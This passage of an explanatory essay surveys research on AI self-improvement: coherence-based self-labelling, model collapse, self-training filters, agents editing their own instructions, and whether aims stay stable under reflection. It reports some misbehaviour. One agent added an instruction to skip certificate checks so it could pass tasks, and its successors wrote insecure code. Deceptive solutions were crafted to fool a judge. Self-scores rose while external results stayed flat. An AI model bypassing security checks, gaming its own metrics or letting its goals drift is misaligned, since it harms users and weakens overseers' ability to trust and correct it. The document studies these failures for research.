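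In a larger experiment, the method labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and a reward model was trained on the labels. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet was then trained to earn high scores from that reward model, while a second assistant learned from a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding, perhaps because the human labels were especially good where answers are clearly right or wrong.

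This result is impressive, but the scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus. That model rated the two assistants about equally, which is weaker evidence about chat and safety than an answer key provides about maths. Wen and colleagues still recommend that people check that a model interprets its instructions as intended.

### Two sauces and a small judge

A model might become more accurate by making its answers fit together. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measure the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model gives the whole set. In their example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 per cent are split equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. The most coherent guess about a stranger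 is mayonnaise on both, because its probability is 30 per cent and each other combination's is only 17.5 per cent.

If the two questions are taken separately, though, mustard is the better guess for the burger and ketchup for the fries, at 35 per cent each. Someone who guesses mayonnaise twice will get both answers right more often, but will average 0.6 correct answers instead of 0.7. So the most coherent answers need not be the most accurate, even if the model's probabilities are correct.

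When the probabilities are not correct, everything depends on how far off they are. Suppose the pretrained model gives the complete set of true answers a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so that b measures how much the truth would surprise it. The designers also know the answers to N randomly chosen questions, and they pick the set of answers that best combines agreement with these and coherence. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee which, at 95 per cent confidence, puts the accuracy of that set at no less than about

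1 − √((4b + 11.5)/N).

With 10,000 known answers, this guarantees 85 per cent accuracy if b is 50, 37 per cent if b is 1,000, and nothing if b is 2,500. These are worst-case limits, and a real model may do much better. A related theorem supports using the prior that best fits the process that generated the data, which in practice means a pretrained model. But both results assume some known answers, and internal coherence maximization uses none. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that searching for coherence alone has much the same effect.

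In one experiment, the researchers used a very small language model as a judge. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard problems in applied maths, and wrong ones designed to convince. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it was given them one at a time. The researchers then put each solution in a group of about five, with solutions to related problems, and measured how much easier this made it to predict. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. Comparing solutions gave the judge information it could not have got from any one of them alone, just as the train passenger learned something by comparing two memories.

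Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid facts that would expose it, which makes it fit badly with neighbouring solutions. They also claim that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. That goes too far, since a careful novelist can make fiction plausible in the same way. Also, GPT-5 produced these deceptions on request, and ones that arise in training might be harder to catch.

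In another experiment, a small model answered the same 100 school maths problems repeatedly, using some of its latest answers as examples for the others. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9 per cent, but knowing to stop there would have required an answer key. On problems outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

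In early trials, the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers that were consistent with each other but often wrong. Qiu and colleagues made this rarer by having the model generate half of its new answers using its original examples instead of the latest ones. The process was meant to rely on the model's current beliefs, but it worked more reliably when it also used these fixed examples, which are an external standard even though they add no new information about maths.

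### Is pretraining the outside standard?

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model begins its search for coherence having already learned from a huge amount of text, so it will assign a low probability to a theory that contradicts most of that text.

Under this reply, the accuracy still came from outside the model. During pretraining, the next word in a document does not depend on what the model believes, so the document is an external standard. Once training ends, the model has only what it absorbed from the documents, as with Anthropic's constitution.

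Both sides can therefore cite these experiments. The models' current beliefs were enough to pick out the right answers, as the reply would lead one to expect. This worked because something outside the models had shaped those beliefs. Yudkowsky's appeal to natural selection has the same structure. Wen and colleagues' results with different models fit this account. On the misconceptions task, a model with 70 billion parameters matched the accuracy it reached with correct labels, while one with 8 billion fell somewhat short.

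But an AI that can rewrite itself may not keep what it absorbed. Wen and colleagues' search changes the labels but uses a fixed model to score them, and Qiu and colleagues' experiment on school maths changes the model's examples while leaving its weights fixed. The scorer therefore stays the same in both experiments, whereas the worry is about an AI that rewrites its scorer too. To test that, each newly trained model would have to score the next set of labels, for many rounds.

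### Replacing the old data or adding to it

In the best-known experiments over many rounds of training, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each model in a series learns from the previous one's output, the later models lose the rare cases and then degenerate, which is called model collapse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work on why the rarest patterns disappear first. If a pattern appears in one text in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, which leaves the next model with no examples of it. For a pattern in one text in a hundred, the chance is 0.004 per cent.

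Pu and colleagues also cite a 2024 remedy, which is to add the generated examples to the real ones instead of replacing them. The town where it rains on 30 per cent of days shows why this helps. If the first model learns from 1,000 real days and each later one from 1,000 days generated by its predecessor, the typical error in the estimated chance of rain is about 14 percentage points after 100 rounds of sampling. If each model instead learns from all the days so far, real and generated, the typical error stays below 2 points no matter how many rounds there are.

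The difference comes from how far each new batch can move the estimate. When batch n joins n − 1 earlier ones, it makes up only 1/n of the data, so the variance it adds is only 1/n² of what it would add alone. These contributions have a finite total:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64.

After 100 rounds, only 1 per cent of the data is real, yet the estimate has hardly changed from the one based on the real days. The old data act as a protected copy, with the usual drawbacks.

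Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem showed how a program can replace its own kernel, cite a 2024 finding that a model trained on real data mixed with even a tiny share of generated text can fail to improve as its training set grows. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and find researchers divided over whether collapse is a basic limit or an engineering problem. They conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be completely closed.

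### When the model marks its own work

A self-training system can also try to keep only its good output. If it has no answer key, it can answer each question several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time on 80 questions out of 100, and that on the other 20 it gives the same wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise. Its accuracy is 60 per cent. If training on the majority answers makes it always give them, its accuracy rises to 80 per cent. Another round changes nothing, because its answers to each question are now unanimous. It always gives the same wrong answers to the 20 questions, so a reward for agreement or confidence will reinforce those errors as much as the correct answers.

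Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on its own solutions for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems, kept some of them according to a rule, and trained on those. The table gives its accuracy on separate test problems, which started at 80.5 per cent.

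| Solutions kept | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random for each problem | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Those with the most common answer | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Those with the correct answer and sound working | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

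The model got worse when it kept solutions at random, and its solutions to any one problem became much more alike. This is drift in a closed loop. Majority voting is also a closed loop, but with it the model kept most of its gains. Its score peaked in the third round and then fell by one percentage point, which is too little to count as a collapse because repeated runs of the same test could differ by one or two points.

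Selecting solutions with the answer key worked hardly better than selecting them by vote. The key kept 46,836 solutions in the first round, compared with 47,561 for the vote, and the model trained with it scored only 0.7 points higher. On a harder set of problems, the model trained by voting scored slightly higher, at 48.0 per cent against 46.2. An external standard adds little if it mostly repeats what the model's own answers already show.

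Zhang blames lucky guesses for the plateau. In one example, a solution contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. Because that matches the answer key, the model learns from the bad arithmetic. Zhang's method, Verified Self-Improvement, adds three checks. The first recalculates the arithmetic and requires at least 80 per cent of the steps the software can read to be correct. The other two look for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. Together the checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers.

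The correction in this method comes from two external sources, an answer key and a calculator. The check for unexplained changes, however, tests only coherence, by comparing parts of a solution with one another. Of the solutions with correct answers, about 84 per cent passed the arithmetic check, 87 per cent the check for unexplained changes and 92 per cent the check for impossible values. If the failures were unrelated, 67 per cent would pass all three, and 66 per cent did, so each check probably caught mistakes that the others missed. Zhang tested one model trained on one kind of problem, and it is not clear how much each check contributed to the final result.

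Chen and colleagues describe more severe failures. One study found that rewards based on a model's own confidence especially favor its confident mistakes. In another, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount they changed fell by 55 per cent, and the revisions mostly reworded what was already there. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which a model's reviews of code became more favorable while the code got worse.

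Other results fit this worry less well. Chen and colleagues report that some models improved at maths, science and coding by filtering their own answers to questions that had no answer key. They also report that in some training runs for coding, performance improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a genuine test of correctness. Self-deception cannot explain that collapse, and the cause seems to lie in the training process.

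In the most encouraging case, an automated system spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. Partway through, its own development score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external test stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a record development score as a reason to reject a candidate. It could make this sensible revision to its own standard because it also had the external test, which it did not control.

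### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Many agents now improve by editing their instructions or by adding to a library of "skills", which are written procedures often paired with code. Unlike a single bad answer, these changes carry over to later tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and also its own method for doing so. Some of its practice tasks used websites that had signed their own security certificates. Software normally rejects such certificates because no outside authority has verified them. To get through the tasks, the agent added a standing instruction to skip the check.

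Later versions inherited that instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, probably because those tasks did not penalise insecure code. The system's practice tasks served as an external standard throughout, but they introduced the error and later did not remove it.

Chen and colleagues cite work in which agents became less capable and less safe as they evolved, even without an attacker. They also cite a benchmark on which skills written by people raised an agent's success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference. Pu and colleagues report that as an agent's tasks gradually changed, edits to shared instructions interfered with earlier tasks. A growing skill library can also make it harder for an agent to find the right skill, and agents sometimes write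 a useful instruction and then fail to follow it.

Tests catch only some of these changes. In a study that Pu and colleagues describe, researchers searched for a compact set of tests for a coding agent. The new tests rejected 60 per cent of the revisions that altered the agent's behavior, compared with 25 per cent for the project's own tests. The new tests also wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the revisions that left its behavior unchanged. Not every change in behavior is harmful, but if the agent made ten revisions that altered its behavior and the tests had an independent 60 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten would be less than 1 per cent.

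The most useful way to measure an agent with editable memory would be to follow it through many sessions, tracking its accuracy, its safety and whether people could still correct it. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement method focus more on gains in ability than on tracking all three together. An earlier survey they cite found little evidence about whether repairs last in later versions.

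### A second look at one's priorities

A model might also change its aims without any training, just by thinking about them. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, asked whether this could become dangerous. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its next steps at the bottom. To handle long tasks, an agent has to reconsider something higher in the stack when a plan is failing. An agent that is good at this will eventually reconsider its broadest aims too. If it behaves well only because it has never examined those aims, its behavior could change suddenly.

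Lucassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that are now old. In one experiment, they gave the models quadratic equations that did not factor neatly and told them to try factoring first, then switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted at intervals to ask whether it was time to switch. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. The more capable model seemed better at noticing when to change methods.

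Another experiment used cards from the strategy game Dominion. The researchers asked each model which of two cards it would rather have, for every pair in a set of six, and looked for cycles in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers showed GPT-4 one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle, it chose to do so every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5 did not.

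These results suggest that more capable models more readily revise preferences that fail a consistency test. This fits the reply that a mind can use its current beliefs to correct itself. But changing any one preference in a cycle can break it, and consistency does not show which preference is mistaken. Preferences among game cards may also be much easier to give up than the aims a model acquired in training.

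Chen and colleagues discuss a related problem they call frame lock-in, in which an agent keeps improving by its own measure after its goal has stopped being worth pursuing. They suggest measuring how much evidence an agent needs before it abandons an outdated goal, and whether it ever drops a line of work whose score is still rising. As of July 2026, they knew of no benchmark for this, although they thought researchers could already build one.

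### How little outside evidence is enough

Chen and colleagues also ask how little grounding a self-improving system needs to keep improving, where grounding means correction from something other than the system's current state. They call this the exchange rate of grounding and list it first among their open problems. Self-improving systems mix in outside evidence by rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the minimum they need.

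They frame this as a search for a minimum rate, relying partly on a claim, which Zenil later dropped, about shrinking shares of outside data. It may be better to ask how much evidence has arrived in total and whether it can reveal the errors the system makes.

The second part of that question matters a great deal in Zhang's experiment. Using thousands of correct answers raised the score by 0.7 percentage points more than using a vote among the model's own solutions. Additional checks on the working raised it by another 5.2 points, although their main tool was a calculator that contained no information about the problems. No single ratio of improvement to outside information fits both results.

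Chen and colleagues see a rough order among sources of correction, which they call a pattern in the literature and not a measured law. Systems improve most reliably with proof checkers, then with tests that run a program, then with learned judges, and least reliably with a model's own confidence. The pattern comes mostly from systems whose results people still audit, since very few of the surveyed papers study a loop that judges its own changes without human review.
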